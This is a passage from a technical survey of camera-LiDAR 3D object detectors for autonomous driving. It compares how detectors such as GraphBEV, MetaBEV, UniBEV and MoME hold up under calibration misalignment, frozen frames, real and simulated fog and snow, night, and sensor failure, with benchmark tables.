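Detectors that look up one pixel for each laser point do worst, because every point gets its image features from the wrong place. KITTI-C's misalignment test leaves the laser points undamaged, and SECOND, which uses no camera, scores 81.59 on them. Focals Conv scores 43.01 and EPNet 35.14 on the same scans, so a misaligned camera is much worse than no camera for these two detectors. KITTI's strict overlap threshold may add to the loss, which could partly explain why lookup detectors lose less on nuScenes-R.

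TransFusion's mask around each projected box tolerates small errors, and the model lost only 0.4 mAP on nuScenes-R. This small loss shows that bad calibration does TransFusion little harm, but because the cameras add so little to its score, the result doesn't show whether its attention mechanism tolerates large errors.

Merging on a ground grid falls in between, because BEVFusion's convolutions can compensate for an offset of a cell or two. In Song and colleagues' setup, the camera grid's cells are 0.3 m wide. Half a degree of yaw displaces a feature 50 m away by 44 cm, or one to two cells, but 5 degrees displaces it by about 15 cells. In their test, misaligned BEVFusion scored 60.8, below the 64.7 of its LiDAR-only version, so here too the camera made detection worse.

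Song and colleagues argue that small objects are the most sensitive to misalignment, but their results only partly support this. BEVFusion lost 13.6 points on motorcycles and 12.5 on bicycles, but its largest loss was 14.3 on trucks, and it lost only 2.1 on pedestrians.

A detector without LiDAR has no accurate positions to rely on. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, dropped from 34.9 to 24.2 mAP on nuScenes-R, losing more points than any of the fusion detectors tested there.

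### Frozen frames

Yu and colleagues found that scores fall roughly in proportion to the share of frozen frames. With half of the frames frozen, the mAP scores are:

| Detector | Clean | LiDAR frozen | Cameras frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
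| TransFusion | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |

TransFusion loses half its mAP when half of the LiDAR frames are frozen, as if those frames contributed nothing, because its candidate objects come from the old scan. On nuScenes-C, where one sensor repeats its previous frame, mAP falls from 66.38 to 43.65 for TransFusion, from 68.45 to 49.02 for BEVFusion and from 64.17 to 51.43 for FUTR3D. All three lose far more mAP from this fault than from spatial misalignment in the same benchmark. The five detectors in MultiCorrupt keep 74% to 79% of their NDS under timing errors.

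Frozen data should be easy to detect, because sensor noise means two real images or scans are almost never identical. A short, steady delay is harder to notice. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) simulates delays on KITTI by shifting the whole point cloud by a random distance. Under these shifts, its detector scored up to nearly 20 AP higher when trained with a random sampling step than when trained without it.

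### GraphBEV: checking the neighbours' depths

GraphBEV changes how BEVFusion estimates depth. The version of BEVFusion it builds on projects the laser points into each image and uses their distances to guide the lifting step. If the calibration is slightly wrong, a pixel on a pedestrian 20 m away may receive the 30 m distance of the wall behind, which places the pedestrian's features at the wall.

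The errors matter mostly at the outlines of objects. In the middle of a car, the neighbouring points have almost the same distance, so a small shift changes little. GraphBEV therefore gives the network the distances around each pixel as well as the pixel's own:

1. The program projects the laser points into the image and records the pixel and distance of each.
2. For each of these pixels, it finds the eight nearest other pixels that also received a laser point. A k-d tree, a data structure that sorts points by position, makes this search fast.
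3. Convolutional layers process the pixel's own distance together with the eight neighbouring distances.
4. A second network combines the result with the image features and outputs new depth probabilities, which the usual lifting step then uses.

In the example, the pixel's distance is 30 m, but some neighbouring pixels are at 20 m. The image features show a person's coat, so the network can learn to rely more on the 20 m reading.

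The size of the neighbourhood limits how large an error it can repair. With KITTI's scanner and lens, neighbouring laser points are about 2 pixels apart within a row and 5 pixels apart between rows, so the eight nearest lie within about 6 pixels. That is just enough to repair a half-degree error. After a 5-degree error, the laser point with the correct distance would usually be far outside the neighbourhood.

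A second module corrects for any remaining offset between the camera grid and the LiDAR grid. Training adds random offsets to the camera's grid features, and a small network predicts a sideways and a forward shift for each cell. The module uses these shifts to resample the LiDAR features, and a loss term penalises the squared difference between the result and the merged grid without the random offsets.

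Song and colleagues trained GraphBEV on correctly calibrated data and tested it with calibration noise. The neighbour search alone raised BEVFusion's score under misalignment from 60.8 to 67.0 mAP, the second module alone raised it to 63.1, and both together raised it to 69.1. The two modules add about 8 milliseconds per frame. In a separate test of the number of neighbours, Song and colleagues report 70.1 mAP under misalignment for eight. But that score, the NDS and the running time all match GraphBEV's results on clean data, so the entry is probably a copying mistake. If the true figure is 69.1, twelve neighbours worked slightly better, at 69.8.

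### Newer results

Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphBEV++*, extend the method to detectors that build their ground grid with queries. They also vary the number of neighbours. During driving, it grows with the logarithm of a point's distance, within limits such as 4 and 16, because distant objects cover fewer pixels. All scores are mAP on nuScenes, with the calibration noise from nuScenes-C:

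| Detector | Clean | Misaligned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.9 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| SparseFusion | 70.4 | 64.7 | 5.7 |
| BEVFormer-M | 70.9 | 63.2 | 7.7 |
| GraphBEV | 70.1 | 69.1 | 1.0 |
| GraphBEV++, based on BEVFusion | 70.7 | 69.3 | 1.4 |
| GraphBEV++, based on BEVFormer-M | 71.4 | 69.1 | 2.3 |

The 2026 version is only 0.2 points better than the original under misalignment, and it loses slightly more relative to its clean score. Its main contribution is that the approach also works with other detectors. It cut BEVFormer-M's loss from 7.7 points to 2.3, and it raised the misaligned score of HVDetFusion, which combines cameras with radar, from 40.1 to 45.0.

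Song and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training on randomly misaligned data. They tested it on UniAD and FusionAD, two systems that take in sensor data and output a planned path. Both then performed better under severe misalignment but noticeably worse on correctly calibrated data.

### Detecting drift while driving

Instead of tolerating a wrong calibration, a vehicle can try to correct it. Online recalibration needs no checkerboards because ordinary streets contain edges that both sensors can see. At the side of a parked van, the LiDAR's distances jump from the van to whatever is behind it, and the image usually changes in brightness at the same place. With a correct calibration, the laser points at such jumps land on image edges. The software can measure this with a score:

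S(T) = Σ (depth jump at point p) × (edge strength at the pixel where T puts p)

T is the calibration that the vehicle currently uses. To test it, the software tries a slightly smaller, an unchanged and a slightly larger value for each of the three angles and three offsets in T, and computes S for all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If the current calibration scores higher than nearly all its neighbours, it is probably right. If many neighbours score higher, a sensor has probably moved, and the software can adjust T towards the best one and repeat. A single scene can give misleading scores, for instance when a shadow lies beside a kerb, so the software should add up the scores over many frames before it changes T.

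Calibration software can recover angle errors more easily than position offsets. An error of half a degree moves every edge by at least 6 pixels, while a 5 cm offset moves an edge 50 m away by less than one pixel, so the software needs nearby objects to detect the offset. With a constant delay between the sensors, the edges of distant stationary objects match on a straight road but separate when the vehicle turns, in opposite directions for left and right turns.

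Online calibration works when a mount has slipped and stayed in its new position. Yu and colleagues, and Song and colleagues in the GraphBEV paper, argue that it can't remove errors from vibration because the sensors move all the time. By the time the software has averaged enough frames, the camera has moved again. Vibration therefore requires stiffer mounts or a detector that tolerates small errors. The KITTI-C scores suggest that the vehicle should switch to a LiDAR-only detector if the software detects a large error it can't correct.

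## Seeing Through Fog: tests in real fog and snow

KITTI-C simulates weather by applying formulas to recordings made on clear days. To check the formulas, researchers need recordings from real fog and snow, which are rare, expensive and hard to label.

### Why fog hurts LiDAR more than cameras

Visibility is the distance at which fog reduces the contrast of a dark object against the sky to about 5%. With a visibility of 50 m, the attenuation α is about 3/50, or 0.06 per metre, and the share of light that gets through a distance R is e^(−α · R). For a car 30 m away, the two sensors fare very differently:

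- Light travels from the car to the camera once, so e^(−1.8), or 17%, of the contrast arrives.
- A laser pulse travels out and back, so e^(−3.6), or 3%, of the echo arrives.

The camera also receives daylight that the fog scatters into the lens. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard model for this, Koschmieder's law:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

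J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, t is the share of light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the fog. For example, a black car and a white van might have brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are side by side, 30 m away in fog of brightness 0.8, the car's brightness in the image becomes 0.68 and the van's becomes 0.82. The picture is pale, but the two still differ by about 34 of an ordinary image's 256 brightness levels, which is enough for a neural network to use.

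The LiDAR has a smaller signal margin. Echo strength falls with the square of distance, so the 3% echo from a car at 30 m is as weak as an echo from the same car 180 m away in clear air. A scanner with a clear-air range of 100 m would stop detecting the car beyond about 24 m in this fog. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) reports a limit of 25 m when visibility drops below 50 m.

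Fog droplets also send back echoes, called backscatter. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculated that in thick fog this echo can be stronger than the one from a solid object 30 m away. The resulting false points gather where the view is open, because a nearby hill returns a strong echo that drowns out the fog's.

### 10,000 km through northern Europe

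Bijelic and colleagues drove about 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December. Their car carried two cameras, two LiDARs (one of them a version of KITTI's scanner), a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera fires a laser flash and opens its shutter only after a delay, so it misses most of the light that nearby fog scatters back.

Seeing Through Fog labels every hundredth of 1.4 million frames. About 5,500 of the labelled frames show clear weather, 4,000 show snow or rain, 1,000 show light fog and 1,000 show dense fog (visibility below 100 m). Another 1,500 labelled frames come from a fog chamber, with visibility set to 30, 40 or 50 m. Later papers call the dataset Seeing Through Fog or DENSE.

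### Weighting each sensor by its information content

Because they had so little fog data, Bijelic and colleagues designed their detector to need none in training. It projects the camera, LiDAR, radar and gated camera data into the camera's view, processes each sensor's data in its own branch, and exchanges features between the branches at several stages.

The exchange depends on entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. For each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, it is

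ρ = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the patch's pixels that have the value i. A uniformly grey patch has an entropy of 0 bits, a patch that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and a patch with 256 different values has 8. Pixels without a laser point get the value zero, so a region where the LiDAR returns nothing has an entropy of 0.

The network converts the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensors' features by them. It can therefore reduce the LiDAR's influence in one viewing direction without reducing it in the others, which the channel weights in Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion can't do. But because entropy measures variety rather than accuracy, a patch full of random false points could get a high weight.

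Bijelic and colleagues trained the detector only on clear-weather data from day and night. During training, they hid sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network learned to work without a sensor before it received any data from fog.

### Scores by weather

The scores are AP for cars at the moderate level, for 2D boxes in the image:

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
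|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.75 | 78.52 | 78.25 | 74.38 |
| LiDAR only | 57.32 | 54.82 | 25.24 | 52.26 |
| Radar only | 8.54 | 13.24 | 13.57 | 10.95 |
| All four sensors, merged at the start | 76.62 | 78.24 | 69.16 | 73.65 |
| All four sensors, merged at the end | 78.02 | 78.65 | 68.46 | 75.28 |
| Feature exchange without entropy | 80.31 | 81.08 | 77.28 | 79.09 |
| Feature exchange with entropy | 85.57 | 87.99 | 81.49 | 83.71 |

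In dense fog, both plain fusion detectors score nine or ten points below the camera alone. They learned in clear weather to rely on the two sensors' data matching, and in fog the LiDAR data no longer matches the camera's. The entropy-weighted detector still beats the camera in dense fog, but its lead shrinks from 9.8 points in clear weather to 3.2, and at the easy level it is slightly behind (87.68 against 87.89). The entropy weighting adds 5.3 points in clear weather and 4.2 in dense fog, so its benefit is not specific to fog.

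The camera's steady score is for 2D detection, which doesn't test how well it judges distance, the task at which cameras are weakest. The scenes also differ between weather conditions. Bijelic and colleagues point out that there is less traffic in bad weather, so fewer cars hide one another, which may be why the camera scores higher in fog than in clear air.

### Training on simulated fog and snow

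Hahner and colleagues turned their fog model into software that adds fog to clear scans, much as KITTI-C's does. They trained five LiDAR-only detectors on clear-weather scans from Bijelic and colleagues' dataset, once as recorded and once with random amounts of simulated fog. They then tested both versions on 786 scans from real dense fog. The scores are 3D AP for cars at the moderate level, with an overlap threshold of 0.5:

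| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training on simulated fog | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 46.00 | 47.38 | +1.38 |
| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 45.03 | 47.99 | +2.96 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 42.99 | 44.01 | +1.02 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 38.15 | 42.75 | +4.60 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 35.23 | 39.14 | +3.91 |

The detectors score 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog, and training on simulated fog recovers one to five of those points. Training can teach a detector to ignore false LiDAR points but can't restore echoes that the scanner never registered. Hahner and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no training and keeps only the LiDAR points that appear in both the strongest and the last echo of a pulse. It raised the score for cars by at most 0.6 points.

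A year later, the same group simulated snow in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022). The simulation scatters virtual snowflakes around the scanner and calculates how much of each laser beam each flake blocks. The beam is about 15 mm wide at a distance of 5 m, so a 5 mm flake there blocks a third of its width. The flake is also six times closer than a car at 30 m, which strengthens its echo by a factor of 36 relative to the car's. The software also simulates wet roads, where a film of water reflects the laser light away from the scanner, so the road surface disappears from the scan.

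Researchers trained seven detectors with simulated snow in every tenth scan and tested them on 1,404 real scans from heavy snowfall. PV-RCNN improved the most, from 39.69 to 41.79 AP, and the other six gained 0.5 to 1.5 points. These scores use the stricter threshold of 0.7, so they aren't comparable with the fog results. Without the simulated snow in training, PV-RCNN scored only 5.7 points lower in heavy snow than in clear weather.

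Training on simulated fog lowered PV-RCNN's score in snow to 38.19, so a detector needs training for the particular weather it will be used in. Filtering out the snow points also lowered the score, to 38.57, because the filter deleted valid points too. Filtering did help the KITTI-trained detectors in Yang and Bos's test. The results may differ because the tests used different filters, or because stray points cause more errors in detectors trained on another car's data.

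### Whether simulated fog predicts real fog

When He and colleagues tested Focals Conv in real fog, they also ran other KITTI-trained detectors, including their own, DiffFusion. The 442 frames came from Bijelic and colleagues' dataset. The table compares the results with the same detectors' scores in KITTI-C's simulated fog, for cars at the moderate level:

| Detector | Sensors | Simulated fog | Real fog |
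|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 79.47 | 13.75 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 74.10 | 30.46 |
| DiffFusion | Both | 73.37 | 31.89 |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR | 72.14 | 28.60 |
| Part-A² | LiDAR | 71.61 | 21.30 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 64.28 | 23.94 |
| Focals Conv | Both | 44.55 | 4.25 |

PV-RCNN is the best of the seven in simulated fog and the second worst in real fog. Focals Conv is the weakest in both, but the simulation would be a poor guide for choosing among the others. The real scores are far lower even though they use a looser overlap threshold (0.5 instead of 0.7). One reason is that three of KITTI-C's five fog levels have a visibility of 150 m or more, while visibility in the real frames ranges from 20 to 100 m.

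Another reason is the move to a different car and country. When Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on clear scans from Seeing Through Fog, it scored 46.00 in real dense fog, compared with 13.75 for the version trained on KITTI. The two sets of test frames are not identical, but the move seems to lower PV-RCNN's score about as much as dense fog does. KITTI-C doesn't measure this loss because its scenes come from the same recordings as the training data.

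The real scans also contradict one of KITTI-C's stranger results, in which PV-RCNN scored 79.47 AP for cars and 0.67 for pedestrians in simulated fog. In real dense fog, Hahner and colleagues measured 46.00 AP for cars and 41.92 for pedestrians. They used a lenient threshold of 0.25 for pedestrians, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most simulators describe fog by visibility alone, although droplet size matters too. In *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024), taking droplet sizes into account changed the simulated car score by about 10% in strong fog. Most simulators also spread the fog evenly, whereas real fog is patchy. In the middle condition of the fog-machine test by Ikeda and colleagues, where the vehicles kept 40% to 70% of their normal echo strength, the vehicle's echo was the strongest for only 26.4% of the rays. A simulator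 with uniform fog would miss this variation because it would weaken all the rays to one vehicle about equally.

Neural networks trained on real scans can learn detail that physics-based simulators leave out. *WeatherGen* (2025) reports that its generated scans resemble real fog, snow and rain much more closely than those from physics-based simulators. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes physical models as oversimplified, and announces snowy and rainy versions of KITTI made with its own method. Learned simulators still need recordings of bad weather for training, so they only partly solve the shortage of such recordings.

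Synthetic fog that looks realistic in camera images doesn't necessarily make good training data. Mohamed and Huang added fog to 270,000 Waymo images, and people preferred their version to an established simulator's in 93% of comparisons. Yet 2D detectors trained first on these images and then on real fog did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. When the learning rate in the second stage was raised tenfold, they did better than the detectors trained on real fog alone, but by at most 1.2 points of mAP.

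### Restoring the damaged data

DiffFusion works in four steps.

1. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into images, starts from noise and produces a clear picture in ten steps, using the damaged photograph as a guide.
2. A 2D detector finds objects in the restored picture.
3. Another network adds laser points inside those objects' outlines, with more points for objects that have few.
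4. A fusion module aligns the two sensors' features on a ground grid and merges them.

On KITTI-C's fog, the first three steps raised the baseline's AP from 44.55 to 69.92, and the fusion module raised it further to 73.37. In real fog, DiffFusion scored 31.89, far above the baseline's 4.25 but only 1.4 points above SECOND, which uses neither a camera nor restoration.

The method is also slow, processing 4.3 frames a second on a fast graphics card while the scanner delivers ten. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 3 m while each frame is processed. The third step also has little data to work with where fog has removed most of an object's points. In *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of driving in bad weather, 43.4% of labelled objects in fog had fewer than ten laser points and 22.3% had none.

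*FogDrive* (2026) uses synthetic driving scenes with several densities of fog. It found that training a 2D detector directly on foggy images, the simpler approach, worked better than clearing the images first. Standard measures of image quality did not predict how well a detector would do on the cleared images. Adding radar to a camera and LiDAR improved detection at every fog density, but the simulation deliberately left the radar data undegraded.

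### Rain and night

Wu and colleagues used real rain and darkness from nuScenes in *CCF*, their study of neglected image queries. Their baseline scored 68.4 mAP on clear Singapore days like those in its training data, but only 41.9 in rain. Much of the drop comes from unfamiliar surroundings, since moving from Singapore to Boston alone lowers the score by 21 points, though some of the Boston scenes may be rainy too.

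The improved training method raised the score in rain by 2.8 points. Training the same detector on all 700 nuScenes training scenes, which include rain, raised it by another 28 points, to 72.9. For the kind of rain in nuScenes, training on data that included rain improved the score about ten times as much as the better method did.

At night, the full training set seems to help much less:

| Detector, trained on all scenes | Sensors | All scenes | Rain | Night | Night, seven classes |
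|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | Cameras | 37.0 | 41.9 | 17.2 | about 25 |
| TransFusion-L | LiDAR | 65.1 | 64.0 | 37.5 | about 54 |
| TransFusion | Both | 67.3 | 67.5 | 39.8 | about 57 |
| CCF | Both | 73.6 | 72.9 | 46.9 | about 67 |

The last column corrects for the lack of buses, trailers and construction vehicles in the night scenes. The mean still covers all ten classes, so if the missing ones count as zero, a perfect detector would score 70 at night. Dividing by 0.7 gives the average over the seven classes that are present. After this correction, the best fusion detector loses perhaps seven points at night instead of 27, and BEVFusion's night score in the nuScenes-C paper rises from 39.47 to about 56, much closer to its daytime 67.50. The camera-only detector still loses about a third of its score. These figures are rough because the seven classes may be easier or harder than the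 other three.

### What real-weather data still lack

Extreme weather is hard to record in quantity. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of driving in North America. People also stay at home in such weather, so the recorded frames show few road users. Hahner and colleagues' dense-fog test contains 1,186 cars, 490 pedestrians and only 28 cyclists. Detecting one more cyclist raises cyclist recall by 3.6 percentage points, which is about as large as the gains they were trying to measure.

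Labels are a deeper problem, because annotators can't draw a box around a car they can't make out. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) left pixels unlabelled where fog made their class uncertain, and its dense-fog test set has only 16 images. If annotators miss an object and a detector correctly finds it, the detection counts as a false alarm. For this reason, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) excluded its coarsely labelled images from object detection tests. Labels that cover only the objects people can see also tend to favour the camera, which may be another reason Bijelic and colleagues' camera-only detector held up so well in fog.

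Researchers have tried to get around this by using evidence that the fog doesn't affect:

- The *MUSES* team gave its annotators data from other sensors as well as the photograph. The labels they could add in this way were much harder for a network to match. Its score for segmenting the images fell from 58.0% to 46.9% when these labels counted.
- *RADIATE* (2020) has more than 200,000 boxes drawn on radar images, which fog barely affects. The boxes are flat outlines seen from above, without height.
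- Ikeda and colleagues recorded each scene before switching on the fog machine, so they knew where every echo should be. This only works for objects that stay still.

Tests of both sensors failing together are the rarest. Bijelic and colleagues scored 2D boxes, and Hahner and colleagues tested LiDAR alone. Another group, He and colleagues, scored 3D boxes from both sensors, but on only 442 frames and with detectors trained on data from another car.

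Fog at night is probably the worst case for a camera and LiDAR together. The camera's advantage in the 30 m example depends on daylight, which crosses the fog between the car and the lens only once. At night, light from the headlights has to travel out and back like a laser pulse, so the fog would let through 3% of the light from an unlit pedestrian 30 m away, instead of 17%. The nearest droplets would also create a bright glare in front of the pedestrian. Bijelic and colleagues' fog chamber recordings include some made in darkness, but their published scores by weather don't separate day from night.

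## Detectors built to survive a failed sensor

The fusion detectors of 2022 found almost nothing without LiDAR, even though their cameras still worked. Since then, research groups have tried withholding one sensor's data during training, choosing which sensors to use for each object, and adding small repair networks to trained detectors.

Yu and colleagues proposed that a fused detector that loses a sensor should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. The baselines are about 65 mAP for LiDAR (TransFusion's LiDAR-only version) and 55.0 for cameras (StreamPETR). StreamPETR is a hard baseline to match because it also uses earlier video frames, which most fusion detectors don't. If a group has also trained its own design on cameras alone, that score is a fairer comparison. Scores in this section are mAP on nuScenes unless another measure is named.

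### Hiding a sensor during training

Sensor dropout requires the detector to find the labelled objects even with no data from one sensor, so the layers after the merge must learn to work with camera features alone. The merging step also has to accept a missing input. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, designed one that does:

1. Separate networks turn the images and the laser points into two grids of the ground, as in BEVFusion.
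2. A third grid holds one learned vector for each ground cell, which contains no sensor data at the start.
3. In four attention layers, each vector collects features from the camera grid, the LiDAR grid or both. Each sensor has its own small network that decides where to collect and how much weight to give.
4. Two more layers exchange information between cells, and the detection head computes the boxes.

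This calculation can run with only one of the two grids. Ge and colleagues trained the detector on cameras alone, LiDAR alone and both sensors together, for a third of the training steps each.

| MetaBEV | Both sensors | No cameras | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.4 | 62.4 | 2.9 |
| Further training with sensor dropout | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Same design, trained on the surviving sensor only | – | 64.2 | 49.4 |

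MetaBEV's flexible merging step was not enough by itself, since the detector scored only 2.9 without LiDAR until it was trained with sensor dropout. After that training, its score with both sensors working rose by 0.6 points, but dropout may not have caused the gain. The dropout stage started from a finished detector, so the extra training could explain it.

Ge and colleagues stress that MetaBEV without LiDAR beats the camera-only version of BEVFusion (42.6 NDS to 41.2). Comparing it with their own design trained on cameras alone is a harder test. That version scores 49.4 mAP, ten points more than MetaBEV without LiDAR. The 49.4 is surprisingly high, since BEVFusion lifts image features in the same way and its camera-only version scores 35.6 mAP in the same paper.

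Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, blamed the lifting step for part of the problem. In BEVFusion and MetaBEV, camera features reach the grid through estimated depths, while LiDAR features already have positions, so the two grids may not line up. UniBEV builds both grids in the same way, without estimating depth. Each ground cell has a query, shared by the two sensors, and a column of reference points above it. The program projects these points into the images or onto the LiDAR features and collects what it finds around them. It then merges the grids channel by channel:

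merged = w_C · camera + w_L · LiDAR, with w_C + w_L = 1

The weights stay fixed after training. Suppose a channel weights the camera at 0.27 and LiDAR at 0.73. A cell with a camera value of 1.0 and a LiDAR value of 2.0 then has a merged value of 1.73. If the LiDAR fails, the camera's weight becomes 1, so the merged value is 1.0 instead of the 0.27 that the original weight would give. BEVFusion places the two grids side by side instead, so it has to fill the missing sensor's space with zeros.

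The weighting turned out to matter little. With dropout training, UniBEV scored 35.0 without LiDAR using learned weights, 35.1 with a plain average and 34.4 with the grids side by side. The mixture of training steps mattered much more. Half the steps in each row below used both sensors:

| Steps with cameras only | Steps with LiDAR only | Both sensors | No cameras | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
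| 0% | 50% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |

Making one training step in eight camera-only was enough for most of the gain. LiDAR-only steps were less necessary, and a detector trained without them still scored 45.5 on LiDAR alone, because ordinary fusion training already relies heavily on LiDAR.

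By its own measure, UniBEV has almost complete redundancy. The fusion detector scores 35.0 with only cameras and 58.2 with only LiDAR, while the same design trained on a single sensor scores 36.9 and 57.8. UniBEV's absolute scores are low, partly because Wang and colleagues trained every detector in their comparison without the usual data augmentation. They also had to rebuild MetaBEV from its description, and their copy scored 25.9 without LiDAR, 13 points below the published figure.

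SB-BEVFusion, which Essl and colleagues published in May 2026, changes much less. It averages BEVFusion's two grids when both sensors work and passes on the surviving grid unchanged when one doesn't. The same later layers handle all three cases, and the training data contain every scene with both sensors, with cameras only and with LiDAR only. With both sensors working, the score rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4. Without cameras, it rose from 56.4 to 64.5, which matches BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version.

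Without LiDAR, SB-BEVFusion scored 20.0, far above BEVFusion's 1.1 but well below UniBEV's 35.0. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV's attention layers explain the gap between UniBEV and SB-BEVFusion. Another likely cause is that they froze the camera and LiDAR networks and trained only the later layers, for three epochs. The camera network had learned its features alongside LiDAR and could not improve during this training.

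*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained with 15% dropout keeps 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras. UniBEV keeps 55% and 91%, so MambaFusion seems to depend on its sensors more evenly.

### Choosing a sensor for each object

Dropout trains one set of layers to cope with every case. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, gave their detector, MoME, three routes to a box instead. One uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features and one uses both. MoME chooses between these "experts" separately for each object query:

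1. The program projects the query's 3D position into the camera features and onto the LiDAR grid.
2. It cuts out a window around each position, 15 by 15 camera features and 5 by 5 LiDAR cells.
3. A router, which is a single attention layer, converts the contents of the windows into three probabilities.
4. The expert with the highest probability computes the box.

Park and colleagues trained the experts on undamaged data for 20 epochs, then froze them and trained the router for two more. While training the router, they hid the cameras in a third of the steps and the LiDAR in another third. They trained it to send every query to the expert for the remaining sensor, or to the joint expert if both sensors were present.

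They started from CMT, a query-based detector with a single decoder that had already trained with sensor dropout:

| Fault | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No LiDAR | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| No cameras | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Front 120° of LiDAR only | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Four LiDAR beams left | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Half the objects without laser points | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| Muddy lenses | 65.0 | 65.6 |

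The largest gain is for the narrowed LiDAR view, a fault the router was not trained on. In this test the LiDAR missed two thirds of the circle, and the router sent 62% of the queries to the camera expert. The gain depends on limiting the router's attention to windows. When Park and colleagues let the router attend to the whole scene at once, the score for this fault fell from 50.6 to 25.7.

Routing also adds little time: MoME takes 274 milliseconds per frame, compared with 270 for CMT. Running all three experts and keeping the most confident answer takes 310 milliseconds and scores only 33.4 on clean data. The score is low because the experts' confidence values aren't on a common scale, so an overconfident camera box can displace an accurate LiDAR box. At 270 milliseconds or more per frame, neither MoME nor CMT is fast enough for a moving car without better hardware or a smaller network.

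MoME's router rarely switches away from the joint expert in bad weather or at night. It sent 99% of queries to that expert in simulated fog, in real rain and at night, and 95% in simulated snow, compared with 94% on clean data. MoME's small lead over CMT in fog (67.9 to 66.3) therefore can't come from avoiding a bad sensor. This may be harmless, since the joint expert still does well in that fog, but it means the router has learned to detect little besides missing data.

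*SARFusion*, from September 2026, addresses this by adding an estimate of the conditions in the whole scene. The detector has the same three routes and a similar router. A learned vector collects information from all the camera and LiDAR features. During training, a loss term pulls this vector towards the text embedding of a sentence about the scene's weather or time of day. On the road, the detector computes the vector from sensor data alone. The router combines the vector with the local windows.

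SARFusion scores 71.1 on clean data, 64.8 in simulated snow and 69.2 in simulated fog. Its joint route alone scores 70.7, adding the router raises that to 70.8, and adding the scene estimate raises it to 71.1. These component tests use only clean data, where routing is least needed, so they don't show how much the scene estimate contributes in fog. The paper charts which routes the queries take when the LiDAR or cameras are missing, but it reports no scores for those cases and no running times.

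ReliFusion, introduced in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025), weights each sensor by its estimated reliability. A network trained on both matching pairs of scans and images and deliberately corrupted ones gives each sensor a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each sensor's contribution by its confidence when merging them.

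ReliFusion scores 70.6 on clean data and 24.6 without LiDAR, twice the 12.4 of the fault-trained BEVFusion but far below MoME. Judging by the equations, the score without LiDAR may be low because ReliFusion looks up camera features using queries computed from the LiDAR grid, so an empty scan also spoils the camera lookup, whatever the confidence weights are. The weights account for only 4.2 points of the score without LiDAR, while a component that uses earlier frames contributes 12.1.

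ReliFusion applies its weights equally in every direction, as Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion does with its channel weights. This may be why ReliFusion scores 44.9 with the 120-degree view, compared with 50.6 for MoME. With only the front camera left, ReliFusion scores 65.9. Sadeghian and colleagues didn't test the loss of all six cameras and report no running time. They give ReliFusion's NDS without LiDAR as 28.7 in one table and 39.7 in another.

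### Repairing a finished detector

Replacing part of a detector means validating the whole system again, which is expensive. Some groups therefore freeze the detector and train a small network that corrects its features. In March 2026, Dong and colleagues (a group in Florida, not the team behind KITTI-C) inserted such a network between BEVFusion's merged grid and its detection head. Their Post Fusion Stabilizer has three parts:

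1. One part averages each feature channel over the grid and uses the averages to rescale the channels. This corrects changes that affect the whole scene, such as darkness.
2. Another estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each cell. Its training target is the share of the cell's laser points that survived the simulated fault, so a cell that goes from eight points to two has a target of 0.25.
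3. The last part computes a correction and adds it mainly where the reliability is low.

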